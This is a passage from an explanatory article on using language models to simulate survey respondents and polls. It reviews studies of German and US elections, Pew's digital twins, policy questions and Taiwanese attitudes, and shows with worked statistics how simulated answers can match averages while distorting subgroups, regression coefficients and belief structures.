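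Only 46 percent of GPT-3.5's answers matched the real votes. Predicting a vote among six main parties is harder than predicting one between two candidates, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 85 to 89 percent for GPT-3. But GPT-3.5 also overstated the total vote for the Greens and the Left, along with the number of non-voters. It understated support for the pro-business, liberal Free Democrats and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Its totals for the two largest parties were about right. The election took place well before the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2021, so its training text probably included the results.

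von der Heyde and colleagues also ran the comparison that is missing for American independents. They fitted a statistical model to the survey, using the same traits, and compared the two on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding a party's voters and not mistaking other people for them. For the Free Democrats and the AfD, GPT-3.5 scored around 0.3 and the statistical model above 0.5. The statistical model had an advantage, because it had learned from the survey's own data on how people voted. Still, it shows that the personas contained useful information that GPT-3.5 did not use well.

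GPT-3.5 used party identification. That works for most people who identify with a party, but only about half of those who voted for the Free Democrats, the AfD or small parties said they identified with the party they chose. For the rest, the model had to rely on other clues, which it used only in part. Its predictions reflected that people who wanted less immigration were unlikely to vote Green, but not that they were more likely to vote AfD.

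Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, since the persona included the relevant opinion. The model's reliance on party accounts for the result better, perhaps combined with limited training text on German politics, but the study does not separate the two. It does show that vote choice is not always easy to simulate.

### When the model also invents the voters

In all the studies above, the traits came from survey participants. A pollster who wants to simulate a new population has to get them from somewhere else, and one option is to let a language model write the personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tried this for every American state, with 1,000 personas per state and increasing amounts of invented detail:

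- The simplest personas used only census data, such as age, sex, race and state.
- The next type added facts that a model had filled in, such as income and occupation.
- A further type added subjective traits, including political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- For the most detailed type, the model wrote a free description of the person.

The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that had also written the personas, how each one would vote in 2024. The census personas came closest to the real result. The more of the personas' detail the model had invented, the more Democratic the simulated electorate became, until the Democratic candidate won all 50 states. The researchers found a similar leftward drift in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections. The results of both were presumably in the model's training text, but that was evidently not enough to correct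 for unrepresentative personas.

This fault can arise before the simulated respondents answer any questions. If a model asked to describe ordinary people in Wyoming produces too many liberals, even a perfect simulation of those people will give the wrong result for Wyoming. The four explanations for wrong answers don't cover this fault, and it has a different remedy, which is to take the personas' politics from survey data or adjust them to match it. The drift also appeared outside politics, where personas with more invented detail were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

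### The 2026 midterms

When a forecast is made before an election, the model cannot have memorized the result. Morris, Leff and Enns simulated 14 competitive Senate races for Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* and finalized their forecasts five weeks before election day. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

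The team adjusted a detailed model of the population to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas per state from it. The adjustment guards against the kind of distorted electorate that Li and colleagues found. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

| 14 Senate races, against preliminary results | Simulated respondents | Polling averages from the same day |
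|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 | 10 |

To calculate the root-mean-square error, one squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count heavily. The measure combines a lean shared by all the races with errors that differ from race to race:

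RMSE² = (average lean)² + (spread of errors around it)²

Removing the average lean leaves a spread of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Roughly, the simulation was nearly as good as the polls at estimating how states differed, but worse at estimating the national mood. The polls picked only one more winner correctly across 14 races, so the evidence that they are better is suggestive at most. Still, the simulation did not beat the polls, even on the type of question where simulated respondents have done best.

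The Republican lean may have come from the personas' link to 2024, when Trump won. A simulated electorate that mostly repeats its last vote will miss a swing against the president's party. The polls also leaned Republican, but by less, so some of the error in both could have come from voters who decided in the last five weeks.

Verasight also compared its simulated results for groups of voters with a CNN poll. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. The study by Sun and colleagues had the opposite error, with simulated partisans who were nearly unanimous. The change from single answers to probabilities could explain this, though the two studies also used very different models. Verasight's largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also least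 accurate for independents, and GPT-3.5 did poorly for Germans who did not identify with a party. Pollsters most need to measure the choices of voters like these, since loyal partisans seldom change the result.

A forecast for the House of Representatives missed in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated respondents invented biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The respondents worked through the questions on turnout and candidate choice in stages, as psychologists believe human survey participants do. The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average at the time.

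The simulation was compared with polls, which can themselves be wrong. If the House polls had understated the Democrats by 3.8 points, as the Senate polling averages did, the true margin would have been 12.5 points, and the simulation would still have been about 6 points too favourable to the Democrats.

A simpler version with only demographic traits was less Democratic than the polls, and the added material moved the estimate well past them in the Democratic direction. The detail that Li and colleagues added to their personas also shifted results to the left. Jonaitis and colleagues caution that their design cannot isolate the effect of each component. Personas that received news gave a larger Democratic lead than those that did not, but there was substantial uncertainty about the difference.

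## Accuracy compared across topics in the same survey

Researchers can test whether the question itself affects accuracy by keeping the personas and the model the same and changing only what they ask. In Morris's 2025 test for Verasight, the simulated figures for approval of Trump were off by about 4 percentage points, according to *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, while the average gap on zoning was about 21 points.

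The 2026 Verasight test gave a similar result. Morris and colleagues' simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a human poll on Trump's approval, about as close as on the vote for Congress, but missed by 11 to 13 points on taxes and Venezuela. Increasing their number from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so random sampling error explains almost none of it.

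Verasight's own summary is that the method works only on "the questions everyone already polls", which attributes accuracy to a question's familiarity rather than its connection to party. Comparing the Trump approval and zoning questions can't show which explanation is right, because the first is both familiar and partisan and the second is neither. The simulation's poor result on the question about tax cuts and social spending is hard to explain either way, because politicians have argued about that choice for decades and one would expect Democrats and Republicans to answer it differently.

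Even the good results were less accurate for subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports an average subgroup error of 10 points in the 2025 test, and up to 30 points for the smallest subgroups. Another Verasight study, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, included everyday subjects such as how often people take a break from their devices for their wellbeing. When a question allowed several answers, the model consistently left out some options that people chose.

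### Thirty policy questions

Shor and colleagues made a broader comparison using 30 questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which asked people whether they supported or opposed policies on abortion, the environment, guns and policing, health care, immigration and trade. Some of the policies are well known and others obscure, and some divide the parties much more than others. The researchers chose 2021 because they could be reasonably sure that every model's training data reached that far, so the knowledge cutoff should not affect the results.

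The abstract of their January 2026 draft counts 18 models, but the tables list about 30, from commercial systems to small ones that run on a laptop. Several sections of the draft are still empty, so the figures may change. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Individual accuracy | PRE | Median topline error | Largest topline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 0.35 | 8.4 points | 27.6 points |
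| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 0.33 | 6.7 points | 30.4 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.0% | 0.32 | 6.5 points | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5% | 0.31 | 9.7 points | 61.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9% | 0.29 | 8.9 points | 31.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 66.6% | 0.22 | 20.2 points | 61.0 points |

The last two columns are the most relevant to the effect of topic. With the same people and the same instructions, GPT-5 mini estimated national support almost exactly on its best issue and missed by 61 points on its worst. All 30 questions are about politics, so a political subject alone does not make a question easy. The draft's error tables are arranged by model rather than by issue, so they do not show which questions the models failed on.

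Most models got the direction of opinion right on most issues. The draft includes a "majority" score that seems to give the share of issues on which most simulated and most real respondents took the same side. If so, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the real majority on 25 of the 30 issues, and the models ranged from 19 to 28.

Claude 3 Haiku was wrong in 27.9 percent of cases, and its PRE means it made 34.6 percent fewer errors than the baseline. The baseline must therefore have been wrong in 42.7 percent of cases and right in 57.3 percent. The other models' scores imply the same baseline accuracy.

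That is a low baseline for questions that include background checks on gun sales, which around nine in ten Americans support in most polls. In a separate test with 200 personas, the majority answer in GPT-3.5's simulations averaged 68 percent across the 30 issues. Its national shares were off by about 10 points on average, which puts the true average majority between about 58 and 78 percent. The researchers may have calculated their baseline by giving one answer, such as "oppose", to all 30 questions, instead of the most common answer to each.

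The difference could be large. If the average majority were 65 percent, the PRE would fall to

(35 − 27.9) / 35 = 0.20

for Claude 3 Haiku and to 0.05 for Llama 3.2, while the weakest model in the draft would score below zero. Knowing that most people support background checks is useful, but it is not knowledge about any particular person.

Shor and colleagues also sorted the answers by the model's confidence. The commercial models were right 71 percent of the time overall and 77 percent when they had high confidence. Gemma 3, a mid-sized model from Google, had high confidence in only a third of its answers and was right on 83 percent of those. GPT-5 mini had high confidence in 89 percent of its answers and was right on 72 percent of those. So the confidence of some models can identify the cases that are easy to predict. These may be mostly loyal partisans on party-linked issues, though the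 draft does not break confidence down that way.

### Errors within the parties

Errors were much larger among Democrats and Republicans than in the national figures. For GPT-3.5, the average error across the 30 issues was 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. The average weighted by group size was 20.6 points, twice the 10.3 points for the whole sample, because about half of the error within parties canceled out when the groups were combined.

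Gemini 3 Flash is a more extreme case. Its median error was 6.7 points for the whole sample, among the lowest in the study, but 20.0 points for Democrats and 33.3 for Republicans. The errors for the two parties seem to have cancelled out, as in the invented housing example.

Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. This may be because many of the survey's policies, such as legal status for immigrants brought to the country as children, are more popular among Republican voters than among Republican politicians. A model that assigned these voters the party's official position would have large errors.

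The researchers tested the models' reliance on party more directly by comparing regression coefficients in the human and simulated data for each issue. They report that the models relied heavily on party across all the issues, and they found much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately. But their averages across issues excluded cases in which more than 90 percent of simulated respondents agreed. Party can make little difference in those cases, so excluding them makes the reliance on party look more widespread than it was.

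They also used all 30 answers to place each person and each simulated respondent on a single left-right scale. The two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.76, so the models ordered people from left to right roughly correctly. But a rule that used only party could achieve something similar. Of 27 models, 26 put the parties further apart than they really were. The draft seems to express the excess as a percentage, and if so, the typical commercial model made the distance more than three times too large.

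Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Their GPT-3.5 figures only partly support this. The average error was 26.9 points for the survey's 121 Black Republicans, slightly below the 29.5 points for all Republicans, even though chance alone should add a few points of error in a group that small. The "majority" score did fall, from 24 of 30 issues for all Republicans to 15 for Black Republicans. Among Democrats, the error was 20.8 points for Black participants and 16.5 for white ones. In these data, error depended more on being Republican than on belonging to a rare group.

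### Taiwan and the question of independence

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* makes a cleaner comparison at the level of individuals. It uses a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's elections in January 2024. The researchers gave three language models five facts about each participant, along with the participant's answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. For each of the 14, the prompt included at least one answer on a related subject.

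The prompt also included how the whole population had answered, so a model could not fail simply because it misjudged the national split. The test therefore measured whether the model could tell respondents apart.

The best language model, Qwen3.5, was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for the majority baseline. A random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3 percent with the same facts after learning from about 960 other participants. The table compares the random forest with the average of the three language models on each subject.

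| Question | Answer options | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party that would best improve welfare | 5 | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Government's handling of COVID-19 | 4 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Whether officials care what people think | 4 | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Trust in the executive and in parties | 4 | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Trend in relations with China | 3 | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Whether government wastes tax money | 4 | 58.4% | 63.3% |
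| Satisfaction with health care | 4 | 57.8% | 64.3% |
| Interest in the presidential election | 4 | 51.5% | 59.5% |
| Whether a strong leader would be good | 5 | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Economic outlook | 5 | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for the governing party | 11 | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Liking for an opposition candidate | 11 | 24.7% | 33.4% |
| Independence or unification | 11 | 23.3% | 56.1% |

The researchers read the ranking as evidence for Converse's idea of constraint, with party-linked attitudes at the top and matters of personal judgment at the bottom. But the three lowest scores are all on questions with 11 answer options, which are much harder to match exactly. A random guess would be right 9 percent of the time on those questions, compared with 25 percent on a question with four options.

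Among the questions with four options, accuracy ranges only from 52 to 63 percent, and the models did nearly as well on satisfaction with health care as on trust in government institutions. Among those with five options, the party question stands out at 67 percent, compared with 44 and 47 percent for the other two. The ranking therefore offers some support for the constraint account, but less than it first seems to. Part of the remaining difference may come from how lopsided the answers were, but the study gives the majority baseline only for all the questions combined.

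Two of the low scores don't fit well with the idea that party-linked attitudes are easy to predict. Few attitudes are more partisan than liking or disliking the governing Democratic Progressive Party, yet the models predicted this correctly only 30 percent of the time. Presumably they could predict who liked the party, but not whether a supporter would rate it 7, 8 or 9.

The independence question is the more serious problem. The researchers call it the central division in Taiwanese politics, so on a simple constraint account it should be one of the easiest to predict. The number of options cannot explain the result, because the random forest did much better on this question than on the other two questions with 11 options. Missing information cannot explain it either, because the prompt included the person's national identity and views on how fast Taiwan should move toward independence or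 unification.

Differences in the spread of answers may help explain the gap in accuracy. The standard deviation of the random forest's predictions was only 0.69 times that of the human answers, while the ratios for two of the language models were 1.24 and 1.12. Many Taiwanese prefer the status quo and may have chosen the middle of the scale. If about half did, the random forest could score close to 56 percent by predicting the middle for most people. The two language models may instead have stereotyped the parties by moving each one's supporters toward the ends of the scale. This does not explain the result for Gemma 3, whose answers were less spread out than the human ones but right only 12 percent of the time.

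The researchers also considered whether safety training had made the models evasive on a sensitive subject. To test this, they removed each model's tendency to refuse requests and compared the modified version with the original. On the independence question, accuracy rose from 12.0 to 18.5 percent for Gemma 3 but fell from 28.2 to 18.6 percent for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. They treat safety training as a tentative, secondary explanation, which seems right.

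### Pew's test on nearly 300 questions

Pew's test, reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), covers many more questions than the others. The average error was 12 points across nearly 300 questions, and the error was more than 15 points on about 28 percent of them. The simulated answers were especially inaccurate for Republicans and for Black adults.

The questions came from three surveys in January, March and April 2026, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 digital twins. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the simulations for March and April began the day after the human surveys ended, so public opinion had little time to change. Researchers also used the January survey to try out different settings, and ran its simulations over several weeks.

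Pew wanted a variety of subjects, but most of the questions turned out to be political. If the political information in Pew's personas made such questions easy for a model to answer accurately, the average error should have been well below 12 points.

Pew published the full answers to several questions that illustrate the faults it found. The gaps between the human and simulated shares, averaged over the answer options, are as follows:

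| Question | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| How well "keeps his promises" describes Trump | 24.3 points | 37 points |
| How well "stands up for what he believes in" describes Trump | 17.5 points | 34 points |
| How often the person has trouble falling asleep | 16.4 points | 41 points |
| Hours of sleep a night | 15.0 points | 30 points |
| How well "a good role model" describes Trump | 10.8 points | 22 points |

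Two of the three questions about Trump, probably the most divisive figure in American politics, produced larger average errors than the questions about sleep. This contradicts a simple rule that models are good at political questions and bad at others. However, Pew chose these questions to make a point, so they are not typical.

The answers on whether Trump stands up for his beliefs are especially odd. Among people, 35 percent said the phrase describes him "not too well" or "not at all well", but none of the twins did. If the model had relied on party stereotypes, many of the Democratic twins should have rejected this praise of Trump. Perhaps the model treated the phrase as a description of his character that everyone could agree on.

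Asked who gains more from trade between the United States and China, 98 percent of the twins said China, compared with 42 percent of people. Among people, 24 percent said both countries benefit equally and 10 percent said the United States benefits more. Choosing the likeliest answer, as in the invented parking example, can lead nearly all the twins to say "China", because that was the most common human answer. Stereotypes that set the parties against each other cannot produce such agreement. Choosing the likeliest answer could also explain why all the twins said China's influence in the world was growing, compared with 62 percent of people.

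Choosing the most common answer does not explain the error on Canada, however. Pew Research Center reports that 77 percent of the twins said Canada's influence was getting weaker, but only 23 percent of people did, so this was very unlikely to be the most common answer. The model must have misjudged what people think about Canada, and drawing answers in proportion to its estimates would probably have given the wrong result too.

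Pew simulated individuals instead of asking the model to estimate national percentages directly, because it wanted to see where the errors arose and because separate estimates for the country and for each group might not add up. Pew notes that earlier research found direct estimates more accurate in general, which it attributes to averaging. A pollster who only needs a national figure may therefore get an error smaller than Pew's 12 points by asking the model for that figure directly.

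The twins left at least one option unchosen on 47 percent of the questions, while people in the human surveys chose every option on every question. The unchosen options were often at the ends of a scale. No twin said that "honest" or "mentally sharp" describes Trump very well, although between a tenth and a quarter of people said so about each phrase. But when Pew listed 13 national problems, the twins were often more likely than people to call an issue a "very big problem", so a general preference for moderate answers does not explain the results.

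### Too little doubt and too much knowledge

Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that on opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16 percent of the time and the twins 4 percent, even though the instructions had told the model that it was realistic for a person not to know about some topics.

Simulating too few "not sure" answers can by itself produce much of the average error. Suppose a question has four options, including "not sure", and the simulated share for "not sure" is 12 points too low. The other three shares must then be too high by a total of at least 12 points. The four gaps add up to at least 24 points, an average of at least 6 per option, even if the model is otherwise as accurate as possible.

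A model that never expresses doubt should also do worse on obscure questions than on familiar ones, whether or not the questions divide the parties, because many more people are unsure about zoning than about whether they approve of the president.

The twins also knew too much. Pew's surveys included 13 questions of fact, such as these:

| Correct answer | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52% | 98% |
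| The Constitution protects the press from the government | 58% | 98% |
| Greenland is a territory of Denmark | 63% | 82% |
| NATO's European members have increased defence spending | 34% | 56% |
| The Constitution does not protect the press from private companies | 33% | 30% |

A model trained on a vast amount of text has learned about the First Amendment, and that information seems to get into the answers it gives for people who would not have known it. None of the four explanations given earlier covers this. It is nearly the opposite of having too little training text on a subject, because the model has learned the subject well but has failed to estimate how many people have not.

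The same thing may happen on some questions of opinion. When Pew asked whether India had been getting stronger, 88 percent of the twins said yes, compared with 30 percent of people. An economist who follows world affairs would probably agree with the twins. Most people seldom think about India's influence, and the model may have given their twins a well-informed person's view. But this does not explain why 92 percent of the twins said Iran's influence had stayed the same, since a well-informed observer in early 2026 would probably not have said so.

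### Successes outside party politics

Some of the simulated answers to Pew's January survey were accurate, including some on topics other than party politics. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one of two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, had an average error of 5 points or less. As one would expect, many are about partisan issues, such as whether Trump's tariffs will help the country and whether immigration officers should be allowed to cover their faces. But the list also includes questions about having a retirement account, worrying about the cost of housing, and finding political discussions stressful or interesting.

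Simulated respondents can do better on housing questions other than zoning. Pew asked whether people would rather live where houses are larger and further apart or smaller and closer to each other, and at least one model got it nearly right. Pew has asked this question for years, while the question about limiting local zoning rules was new, which favours the explanation that models do worse when they have little relevant training text. But the questions also differ in other ways, such as that most people know what sort of neighbourhood they like, while many have never thought about zoning law.

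Approval of Trump is also on the list, although Pew Research Center elsewhere reports a simulated approval figure that was 9 points too high in the same month. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) also shows that the two models did best on almost entirely different questions. If the subject of a question determined how hard it was, both models should have done best on the same questions.

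Two other studies focus mainly on factors other than party. One of them, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), covers seven areas, including health, employment, crime, technology and politics, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Three models answered for groups defined by traits such as sex, age, education, race and income. Overall, their answers were less accurate than giving every group the average answer of the whole survey.

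A model can be less accurate than that baseline even if it correctly predicts which group is more favourable. Suppose 64 percent of graduates and 56 percent of other people support a proposal, and the two groups are equally large. Giving both groups the average of 60 percent is wrong by 4 points each. A model that estimates 75 and 45 percent gets the national figure and the direction of the difference right, but it is wrong by 11 points for each group. On most subjects, real differences between social groups are small, so a model that simulates them can improve on the average only slightly, but it can do much worse if it exaggerates them.

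Ratto found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics, understated them on others, and rarely identified which groups differed most. They erased differences in people's reports of their own lives, such as whether they could access services. Stereotyping alone would not produce both errors. The models may have learned how groups are said to differ in their opinions without learning how their circumstances differ.

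*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's answers with those of their simulated "digital twins" on 164 outcomes in 19 studies, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share false information. Each twin was based on the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, equivalent to about 4 percent of the variation in the human answers. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person.

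In the study by Shor and colleagues, the better models reached a correlation of around 0.4 on policy questions. The contrast fits the idea that party makes answers easier to predict, but it is rough because the study pooled all 30 issues. A model could therefore raise its correlation just by predicting more support for policies that are popular overall.

### Does the party gap predict the error?

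The natural way to test the pattern is to measure the party gap on every question in the human data and check whether the simulated answers are less accurate where the gap is small. None of these studies appears to have published that comparison. Shor and colleagues chose issues that divide the parties to different degrees, but they do not compare the size of the divide with the error on each issue. The Taiwan study groups its questions by subject and infers how partisan they are from the subject.

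The existing data would allow a much better test. A researcher with Pew's answers could fit an equation such as

error = b₀ + b₁(party gap) + b₂(times asked before) + b₃(share not sure) + b₄(number of options) + remainder

with one observation for each question. Thirty questions are too few to separate four influences that tend to go together, but nearly 300 might be enough. The error should be the average error within each party, not the topline error.

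If stereotyping is the main problem, b₁ should be clearly negative, meaning that errors are smaller on questions that actually divide the parties, even among questions pollsters have asked equally often. If thin training text is the main problem, b₂ should be negative and b₁ close to zero. A large positive b₃ would mean that the models fail mainly on questions where many people have no opinion to simulate. The sample would also need more questions like the ones on sleep and retirement accounts, since a mostly political survey has few questions that pollsters ask often but that are unrelated to party.

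## Regression coefficients and correlations in simulated data

Researchers often use surveys to find out who holds a view as well as how many people do. For example, they may ask whether older voters dislike a party more than younger ones do, or whether the difference appears only because older voters are more likely to be conservative. A simulated sample can get the total right and still give the wrong answer to such questions.

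Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had GPT-3.5 answer for Americans in a 2016 international survey, using personas that stated age, marital status, gender, education and country. One question was whether the government should finance projects that create jobs. With neutral answers counted as favourable, GPT-3.5 gave a favourable answer for 92 percent of the people who favoured the policy and 95 percent of those who opposed it. Most of the simulated answers were correct because most people favoured the policy, but they would not have helped a researcher find out what sort of person opposed it.

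### Feelings toward eleven groups

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues used feeling thermometers, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They wrote personas for 7,530 people who took part in the ANES in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included the year and ten traits: age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income, marital status, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. GPT-3.5 rated 16 groups 30 times for each persona, producing about 3.6 million scores. The researchers compared these scores with ANES responses for 11 of the groups, including the two parties, liberals, conservatives, and several racial and religious groups.

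The researchers regard this as an easy test. The ANES is one of the best-known American surveys, and both elections took place before GPT-3.5's training data ended.

The groups' simulated averages were in roughly the right order, from coldest to warmest. Every simulated average was also within one standard deviation of the human one, but a standard deviation here is about 20 points, so an average could be almost 20 points off and still meet that standard.

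The errors were also larger within each party than in the averages for the whole sample. Simulated Democrats felt warmer toward liberals and colder toward conservatives than real Democrats did. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. These errors were often 10 to 20 points, and they made American society look more hostile than it was.

The simulated scores were also too close together, most of all for racial and religious groups. Some of this comes from the way the researchers analyzed the data. For most results, they used the average of each person's 30 simulated scores, and they used a single score only when they calculated uncertainty. Averaging narrows the spread. If B is the variance between personas and W is the variance between repeated scores for the same persona, then

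variance of single scores = B + W

variance of 30-score averages = B + W/30

But W was small even before averaging. Repeated scores for one persona had a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 10 points, while real people with the same traits differed from one another much more. Averaging therefore cannot explain most of the missing spread.

### Which coefficients were wrong

To compare relationships, Bisbee and colleagues put the human and simulated scores into the same regression. With a single trait, it is

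score = α + γS + βx + λ(S × x) + ε

Here S is 1 for a simulated score and 0 for a human one, and x is the trait, such as age in years. The constant α is the expected human score when x is 0, and γ is how much higher or lower the expected simulated score is at that point. The slope β is the change in the expected human score associated with a one-unit increase in x. The slope in the simulated data is β + λ, so λ is the error in the simulated slope. The part of each score that the other terms don't explain is ε.

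The full regression includes all ten traits, each with its own β and λ. The researchers fitted it separately for 11 groups in each of two years, for a total of 22 regressions.

The researchers found that 48 percent of the simulated coefficients differed significantly from the human ones. In 32 percent of those cases, the sign was also reversed, so about 15 percent of all coefficients (0.48 × 0.32) were significantly different and had the opposite sign. If GPT-3.5 had reproduced the human relationships perfectly, only about 5 percent should have differed significantly by chance. In the supporting information, the researchers write that 43 percent did not differ, which would mean that 57 percent did. This conflicts with the 48 percent figure, but both are far above 5 percent.

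These percentages do not show how large the errors were. With thousands of participants, a regression can detect small differences, and a reversed sign matters less if the true coefficient is close to zero.

The simulated coefficients were closest to the human ones for ideology, where the match was good. Party came next, though its effect was generally stronger in the simulated data. The match was far worse for demographic traits. For example, with the other traits held constant, simulated men felt warmer toward conservatives than simulated women did in both years, while in the ANES women felt warmer than men.

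GPT-3.5's simulated scores also depended heavily on whether the persona included the person's politics. With the full persona, a 10-point difference between two real people's scores went with a difference of about 6.3 points between their simulated scores. Without the political traits, this difference fell to 0.9 points.

### How a correct average can hide the error

An invented example shows how these errors can arise. Suppose half of a sample is older and half is younger, and that 60 percent of the older people and 40 percent of the younger people are Republicans. Everyone else is a Democrat. The real scores for the Democratic Party follow the rule

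score = 70 − 40 (if Republican) + 4 (if older)

Older people are therefore 4 points warmer toward the Democrats than younger people in the same party. But more of them are Republicans, so the difference between all older and all younger people is

4 + (−40 × 0.2) = −4

The table compares the real sample with two simulated ones.

| Invented example | Humans | Model that uses only party | Model that also treats age as a sign of party |
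|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Effect of being Republican, age held constant | −40 | −60 | −60 |
| Effect of being older, party held constant | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Older minus younger, ignoring party | −4 | −12 | −16 |

All three samples have the same average. The model in the third column gives party too much weight and age no weight, so the party coefficient is too large and the age coefficient is zero. But a researcher who compared older and younger people without controlling for party would see a larger age difference than the real one, because age is correlated with party and the model overstates party's effect.

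In the last column, the model also associates being older with being Republican. That association is correct, but the persona already states the person's party, so the model counts the same information twice. As a result, the age coefficient has the wrong sign.

Bisbee and colleagues found much the same thing with real data. In the ANES, older people were colder toward the Democratic Party overall. When the researchers held the other traits constant, this difference disappeared in 2016 and, if anything, reversed in 2020. In the simulated data, older people remained colder toward the Democrats even with those traits held constant.

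The missing spread creates a further problem, because a regression uses the unexplained variation to judge how certain each coefficient is. When a trait divides a sample of n people in half, and is not closely related to the other traits, the standard error of its coefficient is roughly

standard error = 2s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the scores. Suppose that s is 20 points for humans and 7 points for simulated respondents, and that each sample has 1,000 members. The standard errors are then about 1.3 and 0.4 points. A coefficient of 1 point would be indistinguishable from zero in the human data but statistically significant in the simulated data. If the researcher averaged 30 scores for each persona, even a coefficient of 0.2 points could be significant.

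Adding more simulated respondents shrinks the standard error further without correcting the coefficient, so the researcher only becomes more certain of a wrong number.

In the 2020 data, voter registration had a marginally significant relationship with feelings toward only one of the 11 groups among human respondents, but a significant relationship with feelings toward nine among simulated respondents.

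### Planning a study with simulated data

Some researchers have suggested using simulated respondents to plan a study before paying for human ones. They would use the simulated answers to estimate how large an effect to expect and how much people vary, and from those estimates calculate how many participants they need. Bisbee and colleagues tested this with partisan hostility, measured as how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The average gap was 47.4 points in 2012, and the planned study would test whether it had grown since.

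For a 99 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 2.33) × standard deviation / increase)²

The figures for 2016 and 2020 combined give very different answers.

| | GPT-3.5 | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 59.9 points | 55.2 points |
| Increase since 2012 | 12.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Standard deviation | 16.1 points | 31.4 points |
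| People needed, from the formula | 31 | 298 |

A correction for small samples raises the required sample to 33 people for the simulated data, as the article reports, and to about 300 for the human data. The difference comes mainly from the simulated data's low standard deviation, which alone makes the required sample 3.8 times too small. The exaggerated increase alone makes it 2.6 times too small.

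A simulation can describe a level well enough and still be poor for studying a trend. The simulated gap was less than 5 points too large, an error of about 9 percent. But the planned study concerns the change since 2012, and the same error makes that change 60 percent too large.

If the researchers calculated the simulated standard deviation from averages of 30 scores, using single scores would raise it only to about 19 to 21 points, assuming the scores for the two parties vary independently. The calculated sample size would still be only 45 to 55 people. A team that relied on the original figure and recruited 33 people would have about a 30 percent chance of detecting the real increase, instead of the planned 99 percent.

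### How opinions go together

Regressions on persona traits do not show whether the right opinions go together in the same person, which is what Converse's idea of constraint concerns. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) measured this directly. They gave 28 language models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 GSS. They estimated the correlation between every pair of questions, assuming that a continuous scale lies behind each set of ordered answers. To account for missing answers and sampling error in the GSS, they filled in the missing answers several times and repeatedly resampled the human data.

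One of their two measures is the share of variation that the first principal component explains. This component is the single scale, built by adding up all 52 answers with suitable weights, that captures as much of the variation as possible. If no answers were related, it would capture 1/52 of the variation, or about 2 percent. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.3, it would capture

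(1 + 51 × 0.3) / 52 = 31 percent

The other measure, effective dependence, also counts relationships that do not lie along one main scale. It uses the determinant of the table of correlations, a number that is 1 when no answers are related and 0 when the others perfectly predict at least one of them. For two questions with a correlation of r, the determinant is 1 − r². A common form of the measure for k questions is

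effective dependence = 1 − determinant^(1/k)

Both measures are useful because the first principal component can miss dependence within small groups of questions. If the 52 questions formed 26 unrelated pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two answers in each pair, the first principal component would capture only 3 percent of the variation, which suggests almost no constraint. Effective dependence would be 0.2, the same as for a single pair.

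Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint among the simulated respondents than among humans. When they controlled for the persona's traits, constraint fell in both groups, but it fell far more for the language models. A simple formula shows what this means. Suppose the same traits explain a share a of the variation in each of two answers, and push both answers in the same direction. If people with identical traits still have a correlation of c between the two answers, the overall correlation is

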